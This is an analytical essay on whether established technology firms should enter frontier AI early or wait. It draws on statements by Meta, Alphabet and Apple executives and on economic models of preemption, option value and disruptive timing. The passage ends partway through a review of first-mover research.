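# The Risk of Late Entry into Frontier AI for Established Technology Firms

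## The argument for moving early and the argument for waiting

An established firm, or incumbent, already has products, customers and profits in a market that a new technology may change. When artificial intelligence reaches that market, the firm can invest at once or wait until the technology is cheaper and it is clearer what people will pay for. It also faces entrants, which are firms new to the market, usually startups, that sell the new technology and have no older business to look after. Companies faced this choice long before AI, but a newer claim is that fast research and generous investors have shortened the time an incumbent can safely wait. Very large sums now depend on whether that is true. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, expected in mid-2026 to put between $130 billion and $145 billion into capital spending that year, up from $72 billion the year before, according to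 *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). Observers disagree about whether Apple is hopelessly behind with its assistant Siri or cleverly sitting out the spending, according to *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. A model can lose that status without getting any worse, because more capable models are released. A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit that a firm gets from entering a market before its rivals. For example, the first café in a railway station may lease the spot beside the ticket gates and keep the passing trade after others open at the far end of the hall. If its customers left as soon as a better café opened next door, opening first would have given it only a temporary head start.

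A fast follower lets others enter a market first, then follows soon after with a comparable product, like a restaurant owner who sees the queue outside a new bubble tea shop and opens one across the street the same summer. The entry window is the period in which a firm can still enter and reach a strong position at an acceptable cost. It usually closes because entry becomes too expensive, well before entry becomes impossible. Similarly, someone who joins a language class in the fifth month can still catch up, but needs a private tutor to do it.

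### The case for moving early

Advocates of early entry reason roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models improve quickly, so a firm that starts late chases a target that moves while it builds.
2. Investors give AI startups enough money to grow large before established firms respond.
3. Lost ground is hard to regain. Customers form habits, good researchers take jobs elsewhere, and the entrants acquire firm-specific learning, the skill that a firm gains only by building and running the technology itself.
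4. Each month of delay therefore costs an established firm more than it once did, and the entry window has narrowed.

The conclusion compares the risk of late entry now with the risk in the past, which makes it harder to establish than it looks. The difficulty of regaining lost ground is the usual argument for a first-mover advantage, and it could apply equally to a technology that developed slowly over decades. The claim that something has changed rests on the pace of research and the scale of funding, but neither does much harm to a latecomer that can catch up later. Suppose a startup wins a million users in its first year and an established firm wins them back in the third with an equally good product. The established firm has lost two years of revenue from those users, which is unpleasant but survivable. The argument therefore depends mostly on lost ground being hard to regain. That premise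 takes the longest to check, because nobody can call a loss permanent after eighteen months.

Quick progress also has a drawback for the early firm. A model it trained at great expense is soon ordinary, and the firm has to pay for each new model to keep its lead. Quick progress favors the early firm if it keeps most of what it learns to itself, but favors firms that invest later if that knowledge spreads.

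### The case for waiting

The reply takes the leak for granted:

1. AI technology spreads and gets cheaper. Researchers publish and change employers, rivals reproduce each other's results, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
2. While this happens, customers, devices and default settings stay with the established firm.
3. Once many firms have comparable AI, the profit goes to those with complementary assets, the things a firm needs to profit from an innovation besides the innovation itself, such as customers, data centers and sales staff.
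4. An established firm can therefore let others pay for the experiments and add AI to products that people already use.

Much of this depends on distribution, the channels through which a product reaches its users, including preinstalled software and default settings. Most people use the calculator app that came with their phone rather than shop for one, and a company that makes a slightly better calculator has a hard time telling them about it.

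Meta has made one of the plainer statements of this advantage, even though it has spent enormously on being early. On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) reported that Instagram had reached 2 billion daily users and that Facebook had more than 2 billion, and described this reach as "a strong platform for delivering new innovations to billions of people." Meta would presumably still have that reach if it spent less and shipped later.

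The argument for waiting is weakest where it assumes that customers will stay. They will stay only while they want the product to which the firm plans to add AI. A default setting on a phone is worth little once people stop using the phone. Timing also matters. A firm whose customers will tolerate an inferior assistant for a year can safely wait if good AI becomes cheap in six months, but not if that takes three years.

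### What company leaders have said

Executives have argued both sides in public. On July 23, 2024, an analyst at the bank Barclays asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry might have built too many data centers by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). People who repeat the remark tend to omit his reason, which was that spare infrastructure has a long useful life and Google could use it across its other businesses, including Search, YouTube and a cloud service that rents out computing power. He was speaking about "us here," and the reasoning would not apply to a firm with neither a cloud business nor a video site. Earlier on the same call, Pichai had come close to stating the first premise of the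 case for waiting when he observed that the various companies' models were "converging towards a sort of base capabilities" and that the next wave of work lay in building solutions on top of them.

Alphabet spent $13 billion in that quarter. By the end of June 2026, it had $811 billion of contracted future spending, as Dina reported. Its cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year and its search revenue 17%, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. This growth is consistent with Pichai's bet but does not confirm it, because we can't observe how Alphabet would have done if it had spent less.

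Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put numbers on the same comparison of risks in September 2025. He said on a podcast that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side." According to Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, he worried that Meta would build for superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to arrive in five years, and that it would arrive in three. On October 29, he told investors that it was right to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for "the most optimistic cases," according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2025).

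This reasoning compares two expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence comes early, *L* the money a firm wastes if it builds fast and superintelligence comes late, and *M* what the firm loses if it builds slowly and superintelligence comes early. Building fast is the better bet when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *M*). Nobody has measured *M*, but if *L* is Zuckerberg's $200 billion and *M* is a hypothetical $1 trillion, the spending is justified when *p* is above one in six. If *M* is only $200 billion, *p* must be above one in two. Pichai's point about reusable data centers is, in effect, that *L* is smaller than it looks.

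Zuckerberg has since been frank about the risk of moving early. In October 2026 he said that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him the plan would work, and that his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had answered that it was not clear at all. Dina notes that the figure is Zuckerberg's own and appears in no filing, but Meta's accounts do show the strain. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 28%, to $60.8 billion, while its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 91%, from $8.55 billion to $784 million. In July Zuckerberg had told staff that the development of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had not accelerated as he expected. None of this shows that the bet is a mistake, since Meta would be spending heavily ahead of returns whether the strategy was working or failing.

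Apple's best-known case for patience came from Tim Cook, then chief executive, at a staff meeting on August 1, 2025. "We've rarely been first," he said, according to people aware of the meeting cited in The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025). He said there was a personal computer before the Mac, a smartphone before the iPhone, and many tablets before the iPad, but Apple had made the "modern" versions. This is thin evidence, because a list of late successes leaves out whatever came late and failed. Yet Cook also called the AI revolution "as big or bigger" than the internet and smartphones, said "Apple must do this," and told employees that a company that did not use AI in its own work would be "left behind."

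Three months earlier, his colleague Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, had gone much further. Testifying on May 7, 2025, in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, Cue said that "Incumbents have a hard time" and named Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems and Intel as once-dominant companies that had shrunk or disappeared (Courthouse News, *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years*, 2025). He said people will still need toothpaste in forty years, but "You may not need an iPhone 10 years from now" (Combs, *Apple's Eddy Cue*, 2025). His explanation was that "Technology shifts create these opportunities" for new entrants (Reece, 2025, citing Bloomberg).

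Cue's remark about the iPhone was striking from an Apple executive, but Apple had a motive for making it. Google was paying Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in its Safari browser, and Cue admitted he had lost sleep over the money. If AI was already bringing competition to search, the judge had less reason to interfere with such deals.

Cook's successor, John Ternus, has continued to signal both patience and urgency. In an interview in late October 2026, he said "I really like where we're at" and that Apple did not want to ship AI "for AI's sake," as Blake reported. Within two weeks, *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) relayed reports that he was pressing engineers to speed up their AI plans.

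### Three things called entry

Some of this disagreement is about what "entering AI" means. A company can train its own frontier model, sell an AI product that runs on someone else's model, or add AI to a product it already sells, and the drawbacks of delay are different in each case.

The argument for moving early is most likely to be right about training frontier models, which takes researchers, data centers and experience. A firm that has never trained a large model cannot simply buy that experience, and the leading models keep improving while the firm learns.

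By contrast, a company of twenty people might sell lawyers an assistant for drafting contracts and pay a model developer for each request. It can start next week with the same model its competitors use. Rapid progress at the frontier helps such a company because its product improves whenever the supplier's model does. But it may lack any protection, since competitors can rent the same model and the supplier can raise prices or launch its own drafting assistant. If it enters late, the law firms will already have signed with someone else.

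A firm can add AI to an existing product with its own model, as Google did when it put AI Overviews, which are written summaries, into its search results. It can also use a supplier's model, as Apple did when it connected Siri to OpenAI's ChatGPT. A firm that decides to add AI must therefore also decide who should train it. A late start does little damage as long as people keep using the product.

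A firm may thus have good reason to wait on one kind of entry and hurry on another. The option of renting also makes *M* smaller in Zuckerberg's comparison, because a company that can rent a rival's best model loses less by having none of its own, unless the rival refuses to rent or keeps its best model for itself.

### Falling behind and losing customers

A firm can fall behind in technology without yet losing customers, but people who write about late entry often treat the two as the same. A bank with a clumsy app may keep its customers because moving one's salary and bills to another bank is a nuisance. In another example, Apple's iPhone sales set a record in September 2026 and more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in use, even though the revamped Siri lagged well behind the leading chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic (Herrera, 2026, *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon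 is over*).

A firm can also lose usage to AI products when it has a capable model of its own. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen in April 2025 for the first time in 22 years, and attributed the drop to people asking AI products instead. Google denied that the volume had dropped, according to TechSpot. If Cue was right, Google was losing searches while it had Gemini.

The case for waiting requires only that a firm can trail in technology for a while and keep its customers. Those who urge early entry can accept this and answer that the customers will leave later, all at once. Apple's record quarter does not settle the dispute, because people replace phones only every few years and assistants that shop or check bank statements on their own are new. Gene Munster, an investor in Apple, calls such personalized agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem," presumably because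 people who use another company's agent for errands have less reason to care which phone they own. Ternus himself described Siri to analysts as still "primarily request-based."

### What each kind of evidence can show

Executives' statements are good evidence of what they believed at the time, or wanted investors, staff or a judge to believe. Testing the two arguments requires other evidence. Capability measurements, which compare models on the same tasks, show how far one developer trails another, but not whether customers notice. Sales and usage data show whether customers stay or leave, though usually some time after the decision that caused it, and seldom with the reason. Financial records show what a firm spent and earned, but not what it would have earned had it chosen differently.

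The effect of distribution is easier to isolate than most, because a court order or an experiment sometimes changes a default setting while the product stays the same. Researchers can count how often early entrants in past industries kept their lead, provided they also track down the pioneers that failed and left few records. How closely any past industry resembles AI is a matter of judgment. The history of a single company can show how a lead was won or wasted, but not how common the pattern is. Economic models can establish exactly which conditions make waiting worthwhile, but other evidence is needed to tell whether those conditions hold.

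## Economic models of when waiting pays

Economists agree that an established firm's incentive to adopt a new technology is the profit it would earn with the technology minus the profit it would earn without it. They have drawn opposite conclusions from this definition, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a firm that doesn't adopt the technology.

### What an incumbent gains and what it protects

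In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow analyzed how much a monopolist with no threat from rivals would gain from a cheaper way of making its product. The monopolist already earns a profit, so it gains only the increase, whereas a firm in a competitive industry earns little or nothing beforehand, so almost all its profit from the same invention is a gain. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect, as Gilbert explains in the 2006 survey *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*

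Suppose customers buy 20 − *P* units of a product at price *P*, and each unit costs 10 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 15, which sells 5 units and earns 25. An invention that cuts the unit cost to 8 lets it charge 14, sell 6 units and earn 36, so the invention is worth 11 to it. Now suppose instead that many firms sell the product at its cost of 10, and one of them patents the invention. By charging just under 10, that firm can take the whole market, sell about 10 units at a margin of about 2 and earn about 20, having earned nothing before. The invention is therefore worth nearly twice as much to that firm as to the monopolist.

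Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist is seldom so secure. In their model, the monopolist and an outsider compete for the patent, and whichever invests more wins it. If the outsider wins in the example above, it has a unit cost of 8 and competes with the old monopolist, whose unit cost is still 10. If each chooses how much to produce given the other's output, the outsider earns about 22 and the old monopolist about 7. The outsider will pay up to 22 for the patent, but the monopolist will pay up to 29, because it earns 36 if it wins and 7 if it loses. The threat of entry raises the invention's value to the monopolist from 11 to 29.

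The incumbent outbids the outsider because one seller earns more than two competing sellers earn between them. This supports moving early only under narrow conditions. Gilbert points out that the biggest spender must be almost certain to win the patent, the patent must keep everyone else out, there must be no other way into the market, and the incumbent must have no competition in its old product. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. No single patent covers it, and an incumbent that beats one startup to a product still faces the others, so it can spend 29 without protecting its monopoly.

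The result also fails if the winner can sell the patent after the race, as Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. In the example, the patent is worth 22 to the outsider and 29 to the incumbent, so both gain if the outsider sells it to the incumbent for 25. An incumbent that expects to be able to buy the patent has less reason to race for it. The equivalent for an AI firm would be to license a startup's model or buy the startup, if the startup is willing and the competition authorities don't object.

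Arrow compared incentives to make production cheaper, but much of AI consists of new products, for which his ranking can reverse. A monopolist may earn more from a new product than an outsider could, because it can sell both the old and new versions to customers with different budgets. In one model of differentiated products, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a monopolist has the greater incentive exactly when the new product is the better one. Gilbert's survey gives two conditions under which competition reliably provides the stronger incentive: intense competition in the old product, and a new product that makes the old one obsolete. For example, an accounting software company can sell a basic version and a more expensive one with an AI assistant. If the assistant can keep the books without the software, the company can no longer profit from selling both.

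The replacement effect slows incumbents and the threat of entry hurries them, so which effect is larger is an empirical question. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) compares the two among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, when smaller drives repeatedly displaced larger ones. An earlier version of the study (Igami, 2013) reported that only about half of the incumbents ever made the next generation of drive, and that those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants.

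To explain the gap, Igami estimated from prices and sales how readily buyers substituted new drives for old, calculated what each firm would earn against any number of competitors, and found the innovation costs that best accounted for what the firms had done. Igami then simulated the industry with firms that ignored one motive at a time. Reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57% of the incumbents' lag. They held back even though they had strong motives to preempt rivals and could innovate more cheaply than the entrants. Much of what looks like corporate sluggishness may therefore have been a sensible calculation, but the firms that never switched still gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank.

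### Races to be first

A new technology usually becomes cheaper to adopt as time passes, so a firm that waits gives up profit now in exchange for a lower cost later. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) set out this trade-off for firms that must also consider what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, then examined what the threat of preemption does to the timing. (Preemption means entering early in order to discourage or delay a rival.)

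Suppose that being the first of two firms to adopt is worth 2 in year one, 5 in year two and 8 in year three, and that being second is worth 5. Both firms would like to be first in year three. Each knows this, so one plans to move slightly sooner and take almost 8, the other plans to move sooner still, and the date gets earlier until it reaches year two. It stops there because being first is then worth no more than being second. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. Competing to be first eliminates the extra 3 that the leader would have earned by waiting until year three.

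The firm that enters first in such a race may have been right to hurry even if it earns no more than the firm it beat. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that profits need not be equal when more than two firms compete, and that two firms can both wait and adopt late together if the gain from going first is small enough. A race is therefore likely where entering first brings a large and lasting advantage, and whether it does so in AI is disputed.

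*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) describes how, in some models of patent races, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to make the rival give up. A lead no longer has this effect when the trailing firm can leapfrog, meaning that it can reach the next advance without first fully catching up.

In all these races, the technology stops improving once it is ready for sale, but *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models one that keeps improving. Two firms have access to the same technology, its quality rises steadily, and each firm chooses a single time to turn it into a product. Launching later means a better product but fewer years of sales. After the first firm has launched, the second chooses the delay that best balances quality against years of sales.

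Two patterns can result. One is a race, in which the leader launches too soon and the firms end up equal. In the other, which Dutta and colleagues call a maturation equilibrium, the leader launches at its own ideal date and has a temporary monopoly, but earns less over its lifetime than the follower, which has the better product. In their example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, which leaves room for both a cheap, basic product and an expensive, better one. The follower's profit in this example grows in proportion to its quality advantage, so its best delay is one divided by the discount rate, or ten years at a rate of 10% a year. That figure is not a basis for AI strategy, but it shows that the model can justify a long wait when only quality matters.

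The incumbent may launch before an outsider, contrary to the usual expectation that incumbents lag because they have more to lose. The incumbent is reluctant to damage its existing sales, so if it had to be the low-quality firm, it would choose a later launch date than an outsider would. The outsider can exploit this by deliberately letting its own best date for an early launch pass. The incumbent then knows that the outsider intends to wait for the better product, and launches the lower-quality product first.

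The follower wins in this model partly because each firm launches only once. AI developers can replace the AI model behind a product every few months, so OpenAI did not have to keep selling the 2022 version of ChatGPT. An early firm that can upgrade cheaply need not end up with the worse product. Whether waiting pays then depends on how much later advances can improve a system that a firm has already built.

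### Deploying, piloting or waiting

The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by keeping the choice to invest open until it knows more. Suppose a system costs 1.5 to build and will turn out to be worth either 1 or 3.5, with equal odds. Its average value is 2.25, so a firm that must decide before knowing the outcome can expect to gain 0.75 by building. If the firm can wait to find out, it builds nothing in the bad case and gains 2 in the good case, for an expected gain of 1. The option value of waiting is the difference, 0.25.

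*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this idea to a company that wants to use AI in its own operations. The company can deploy a full system now, run a small pilot, or wait. One period later it sees how good AI has become. If it has piloted or waited, it can then decide whether to deploy. The table explains Tewari's symbols (with *m*₁ for the future quality of AI) and gives illustrative values.

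| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | how much the task is worth to the firm | 1 |
| *k*₀ | the firm's own skill at using AI today | 1 |
| *m*₀ | the quality of the best AI today | 1 |
| *m*₁ | the quality of the best AI next period, with average μ | 1.5 or 3, equal odds |
| *I* | the cost of full deployment, which the firm cannot get back | 1.5 |
| δ | the value today of 1 earned next period | 0.9 |
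| ρ | the share of AI's later improvement that a system built today picks up | 0.3 |
| *d* | the skill the firm gains from full deployment | 0.2 |
| ℓ | the skill the firm gains from a pilot | 0.3 |
| *p* | the cost of a pilot | 0.1 |

In any period, a working system earns *A* times the firm's skill times the quality of the AI. The three choices are then worth the following, where E means the average over possible futures and "max" means that the firm deploys only if doing so beats zero:

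- Deploy = *A* × *k*₀ × *m*₀ − *I* + δ × *A* × (*k*₀ + *d*) × [*m*₀ + ρ × (μ − *m*₀)]
- Wait = δ × E[max(*A* × *k*₀ × *m*₁ − *I*, 0)]
- Pilot = −*p* + δ × E[max(*A* × (*k*₀ + ℓ) × *m*₁ − *I*, 0)]

A firm that deploys today earns 1 and pays 1.5, so it initially loses 0.5. The average quality of AI then rises by 1.25, but the installed system gains only 30% of that and performs at 1.375. With its skill now at 1.2, the firm earns 1.65 next period, which is worth 1.485 today. Subtracting the initial loss, deploying is worth about 0.99.

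A firm that waits gains nothing if quality reaches only 1.5, because the system would earn exactly what it costs. If quality reaches 3, the firm gains 1.5. The average gain is 0.75, or 0.68 in present value.

A pilot raises the firm's skill to 1.3, so a system built next period would earn 1.95 or 3.9. Subtracting the cost of deployment leaves 0.45 or 2.4, an average of 1.425. Discounting this average and subtracting the cost of the pilot gives 1.18, the best of the three options.

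Now suppose AI progresses faster, so that next period's quality is 2.5 or 4.

| | Future quality 1.5 or 3 | Future quality 2.5 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1.18 | 2.35 |
| Deploy | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Wait | 0.68 | 1.58 |

Every option has become more valuable, but waiting is now worth more than deploying. The extra unit of quality adds 0.9 to the value of waiting, because a firm that builds later gets all of it, but only 0.32 to the value of deploying, because a system already in place gets 30% of it. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. It contradicts the argument that fast progress leaves less time to wait, at least for a firm whose early investment would soon be out of date.

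The paradox goes away if the firm can upgrade cheaply. In this example, faster progress would strengthen the case for deploying over waiting if the installed system gained more than about 83% of later improvements. Immediate deployment is better than both waiting and the pilot if the system gains at least 45% of the improvement under slower progress, or 73% under faster progress.

Tewari writes about companies that use AI, but the same reasoning applies to companies that sell it. A company that builds its product on a rented model benefits from most later progress, so it loses little by starting now. A company that trains its own frontier models benefits much less from later progress and has more reason to wait, unless training teaches it things it could not learn for less money.

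Unpredictable progress also makes waiting more valuable. If the two possible qualities in the first column were 1 and 3.5, the average would still be 2.25 and deploying would still be worth 0.99. But the value of waiting would rise from 0.68 to 0.90, and that of a pilot from 1.18 to 1.27, because a firm that has not yet committed benefits if quality turns out high and can walk away if it turns out low.

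In a further version of the model, the firm can wait as long as it likes while AI improves at an uncertain pace. It should then wait until the system is worth some multiple of its cost, even if investing sooner looks profitable. With Tewari's illustrative discount rate of 10% and growth rate of 2.5%, the multiple is about 1.9 if the yearly volatility of progress is 20%, and about 2.9 if it is 40%.

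The pilot's success depends on the generous assumption that a small experiment teaches the firm more than full deployment does (0.3 against 0.2 in the worked example, and 0.4 against 0.2 in Tewari's own baseline). If the pilot taught only 0.1, it would be worth 0.78 with the slower progress, and deploying at once would be the best choice. With the faster progress, the pilot would be worth 1.77 and would again be the best choice. Tewari recognizes that a polished demonstration may teach a company nothing it can use later, and recommends pilots that answer questions likely to outlast the current model, such as which data the company may lawfully use and how to judge the output.

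Tewari works at an investment firm that specializes in AI and may gain or lose from how companies time their spending. The paper presents its numbers as illustrations, not estimates of any real company's returns. Its largest omission for an incumbent is that the main model has no rivals, so a company that waits still has the same customers available next period.

### Extension: adding rivals to Tewari's model

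As a simple correction, Tewari suggests subtracting the cost of delay from the values of waiting and piloting. With the faster progress, waiting is worth 1.58 and deploying 1.31. Deploying becomes better than waiting once rivals take more than 0.27, or about 17% of the value of waiting, from the firm that waits. A pilot remains better than deploying until it loses about 44% of its value.

A loss of 17% is easy to imagine. A software company that waits a year might find that one in five customers has signed a long contract with a rival. But the calculation assumes that a firm that deploys immediately loses nothing to rivals. If that firm lost 10% of its value to them, a firm that waits could lose about 25% before waiting became the worse choice.

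The correction uses a fixed loss, but the actual loss depends on when rivals enter, and they time their entry taking into account how the incumbent is likely to respond. Tewari leaves that interaction for future work.

### Outside progress against firm-specific learning

*Disruptive Timing* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an incumbent that sells a product based on an existing technology and an entrant with a new technology. The entrant chooses whether and when to enter, and the incumbent then chooses whether and when to switch to the new technology. Both pay a fixed cost to adopt it, and both look ahead. Neither is complacent or badly informed, so an incumbent that fails does so despite making the best decision available.

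Each technology improves through outside progress and firm-specific learning. Outside progress comes from science, suppliers and the wider market, and benefits any firm that uses the technology. Firm-specific learning comes only from a firm's own use of it. CKGSB's *Companies Can Use Timing as their Strategy in Disruptive Competition* (2026), a summary from the business school where Chu teaches, presents the outcome as a race between the two. An incumbent that switches benefits from all the outside progress to date, but it loses what it had learned about the old technology and starts learning the new one from zero.

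The results depend on how fast the new technology gains on the old one through outside progress alone. In the slow case, the incumbent learns to use the old technology at least as fast as the new one gains on it. Switching then becomes less attractive over time, so the incumbent either switches as soon as the entrant appears or never does. For example, if a bank improves its branches faster than mobile banking improves, and switching isn't worthwhile this year, it will be even less worthwhile next year. An entrant can exploit this by waiting to enter until the incumbent is too committed to the old technology to respond.

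In the fast case, the new technology gains more quickly than the incumbent learns, so switching becomes more attractive to the incumbent over time. It may let the entrant take customers for a while, keep earning from the old product and switch later. The entrant's incentive is the opposite of what it was in the previous case. Entering early lets it build up learning that the incumbent will lack, which can delay or prevent the incumbent's switch.

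Together the two cases produce six patterns, the last of which Chu and colleagues do not count as disruption.

| Pattern | Entrant | Incumbent | What happens to the market | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | enters at once | never switches | the entrant eventually takes all of it | Seagate's small disk drives against IBM's larger ones |
| Postponed | delays | never switches | the entrant eventually takes all of it | Cloudflare against Akamai, in content delivery |
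| Passing | enters at once | switches later | the entrant gains, then shares stay fixed | ChatGPT against Google Search |
| Phased | delays | switches later still | the entrant gains, then shares stay fixed | Samsung's folding phones against Apple |
| Partial | enters at once | switches at once | the firms split it from the start | Robinhood's free trading against Charles Schwab |
| Pretend | enters at once | never switches | the entrant gains some customers, then loses them all | none |

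The examples illustrate the patterns but do not test them. Cloudflare delivers content using software and ordinary computers, an approach that had been well known for more than ten years when the company entered the market. By then Akamai had a worldwide network of specialized hardware that it could not easily abandon. Chu and colleagues admit they cannot tell whether Cloudflare waited on purpose.

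Regardless of other conditions, the incumbent never switches if doing so costs at least as much as the present value of splitting the market evenly forever. Staying below that limit is hard for a company considering training a frontier model but easy for one that can rent. Chu and colleagues therefore advise incumbents to lower their switching costs before they need to switch, and to do so publicly, because an entrant that expects a quick response may stay out.

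### Why moderate progress can be the most dangerous

*Disruptive Timing* finds that a new technology is more likely to drive an incumbent out altogether when it improves at a moderate pace than when it improves very fast. If it improves very slowly, it never becomes good enough and the entrant loses. If it improves very fast, the incumbent can see that switching will be profitable and eventually switches, provided that the cost is low. At a moderate pace, the new technology stays inferior for years while the incumbent gets better at the old one, and by the time the threat is plain the incumbent has too much to give up. In the examples of complete defeat that Chu and colleagues cite, the threat took as long as a decade or more to materialize.

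If AI belongs in the fast case, this is good news for incumbents of a limited kind. Survival in the model can mean survival with very few customers. Once both firms use the new technology, they benefit equally from outside progress and learn at the same speed, so the entrant stays ahead by whatever it learned before the incumbent switched. The incumbent's market share is then

1 / (1 + exp(λ × delay / β)),

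where λ is the speed of firm-specific learning, the delay is the time between the entrant's arrival and the incumbent's switch, and β measures how much customers' tastes vary.

Chu and colleagues illustrate passing disruption with λ at 1.2, β at 1 and a delay of 3.14 periods. By this formula, the late incumbent survives but keeps only about 2% of the market. In their example of phased disruption, the delay is 1.945 periods and the incumbent keeps about 9%.

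A rational choice can still lead to such a poor result because the illustrations discount the future heavily. A dollar earned one period later is worth 45 cents, and a dollar earned at the switching date in the passing example is worth about 8 cents when the entrant first appears. The incumbent is in effect taking what profit it can from its old business now. A more patient owner would give more weight to the years after the switch.

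The percentages come from chosen parameters, not data, and small changes to those parameters change the percentages substantially. With the same speed of learning, an incumbent that switches immediately keeps 50%, one that waits half a period keeps 35%, and one that waits a full period keeps 23%. If customers' tastes varied three times as much, the incumbent with 2% would have 22%.

The shares depend above all on the assumption that the learning gap never closes, so the entrant's head start stays the same size after the incumbent switches. If published research and departing staff closed half of that gap, the incumbent in the passing example would recover to a share of about 13%, or to 50% if they closed all of it. How quickly such gaps close among AI developers is therefore a central question that cannot be settled with this model.

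The formula also leaves out the incumbent's other advantages. In an extension, Chu and colleagues add complementary assets, such as an existing sales force, that make the incumbent's version of the new product more valuable to customers. In the passing example, an advantage of about 3.8 on the model's scale of customer value would cancel the entrant's head start and restore an even split. Arguing for waiting therefore means claiming that distribution is worth at least that much.

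Several of the model's simplifications matter for AI. In the model, learning adds the same amount each period, but Chu and colleagues note that AI products may improve at a changing rate, because learning slows or because each new user makes the product better for the others. The model has only two firms, and the incumbent cannot license the entrant's technology or buy the entrant. In the main version, the incumbent must also drop its old product to adopt the new one, but Chu and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold when it can sell both.

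An incumbent may be able to start learning about a new technology before switching to it. In *Disruptive Timing*, it learns nothing about the technology until it switches, whereas in Tewari's model it can learn something about it through a pilot. Together, the models suggest that an incumbent could keep selling its old product, start learning early and face a much smaller gap when it switched. Neither paper analyzes this combination, and it would help only if small experiments taught the firm the same things as serving millions of customers.

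### Google and ChatGPT

Chu and colleagues argue that Google had good reason to delay its move into generative AI, though many observers thought it had failed to see the threat. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and gained more than 100 million users within two months. In their account, answering searches with generative AI was expensive, legally risky and hard to make money from, while conventional search was extremely profitable. Switching at once would have cost Google tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, so it could reasonably let ChatGPT grow and switch when the technology had become cheaper.

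If so, Google was on the path of passing disruption. Chu and colleagues add that perfect and passing disruption look identical as they happen and can be told apart only years or decades later. The explanation is hard to refute until then, because a firm that is waiting wisely behaves the same way as one that is failing. It is also less flattering to Google than it sounds, because the late incumbent keeps so little in the paper's own illustration.

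But Google differs from that incumbent in two ways that should help it. It had worked on the technology for five years before ChatGPT appeared, so it had already done some of the learning, and it could add AI-written summaries to its search results without abandoning search. Its later results bear on whether those differences were enough.

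## What past industries show about order of entry

In the models, a late incumbent may end up with 2% of a market or half of it, depending on whether the early firm's head start lasts. Older industries offer a long record of early and late entrants, but researchers have found it hard to interpret.

Most of them start from a framework that the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery published in 1988. They argued that entering first helps a firm only through some specific mechanism, and they named three:

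- **Technological leadership.** The early firm keeps an invention to itself through patents or secrecy, or learns to make the product more cheaply than its rivals can.
- **Scarce assets.** It takes the best sites, suppliers or place in customers' minds before its rivals arrive.
- **Switching costs.** Its customers have trained their staff on the product or bought accessories for it, so a rival must offer much more to win them over.

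Ten years later they added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) recommend suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism.

The first firm may do worse than its followers, who can learn from its mistakes, sell to customers it has educated and copy its technology for less. In research from 1981, Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. They did so within four years in 60% of cases.

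Lieberman was still doubtful in a 2026 interview for UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, saying, "On balance, first-movers don't do well." He once tried to test for first-mover advantage among 1990s internet companies, but gave up over questions such as whether two firms that enter two days apart both count as first.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

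Studies from the 1980s seemed to show that pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, did very well. Many used a database called PIMS, in which managers described their own businesses. In one sample of consumer goods, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%.

These surveys had survivor bias because they covered only businesses that still existed. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a different product, five fold, and the other five each have 30% of their market. A survey of the survivors would find an average share of 30%, but the average for all ten is 15%. PIMS also let managers classify their business as "one of the pioneers," and 52% of businesses were classified this way, including several in the same market.

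Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid both problems by using books and magazines written, where possible, when each product was new. Such sources can correct false memories. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising," a description a modern reader might expect to refer to McDonald's.

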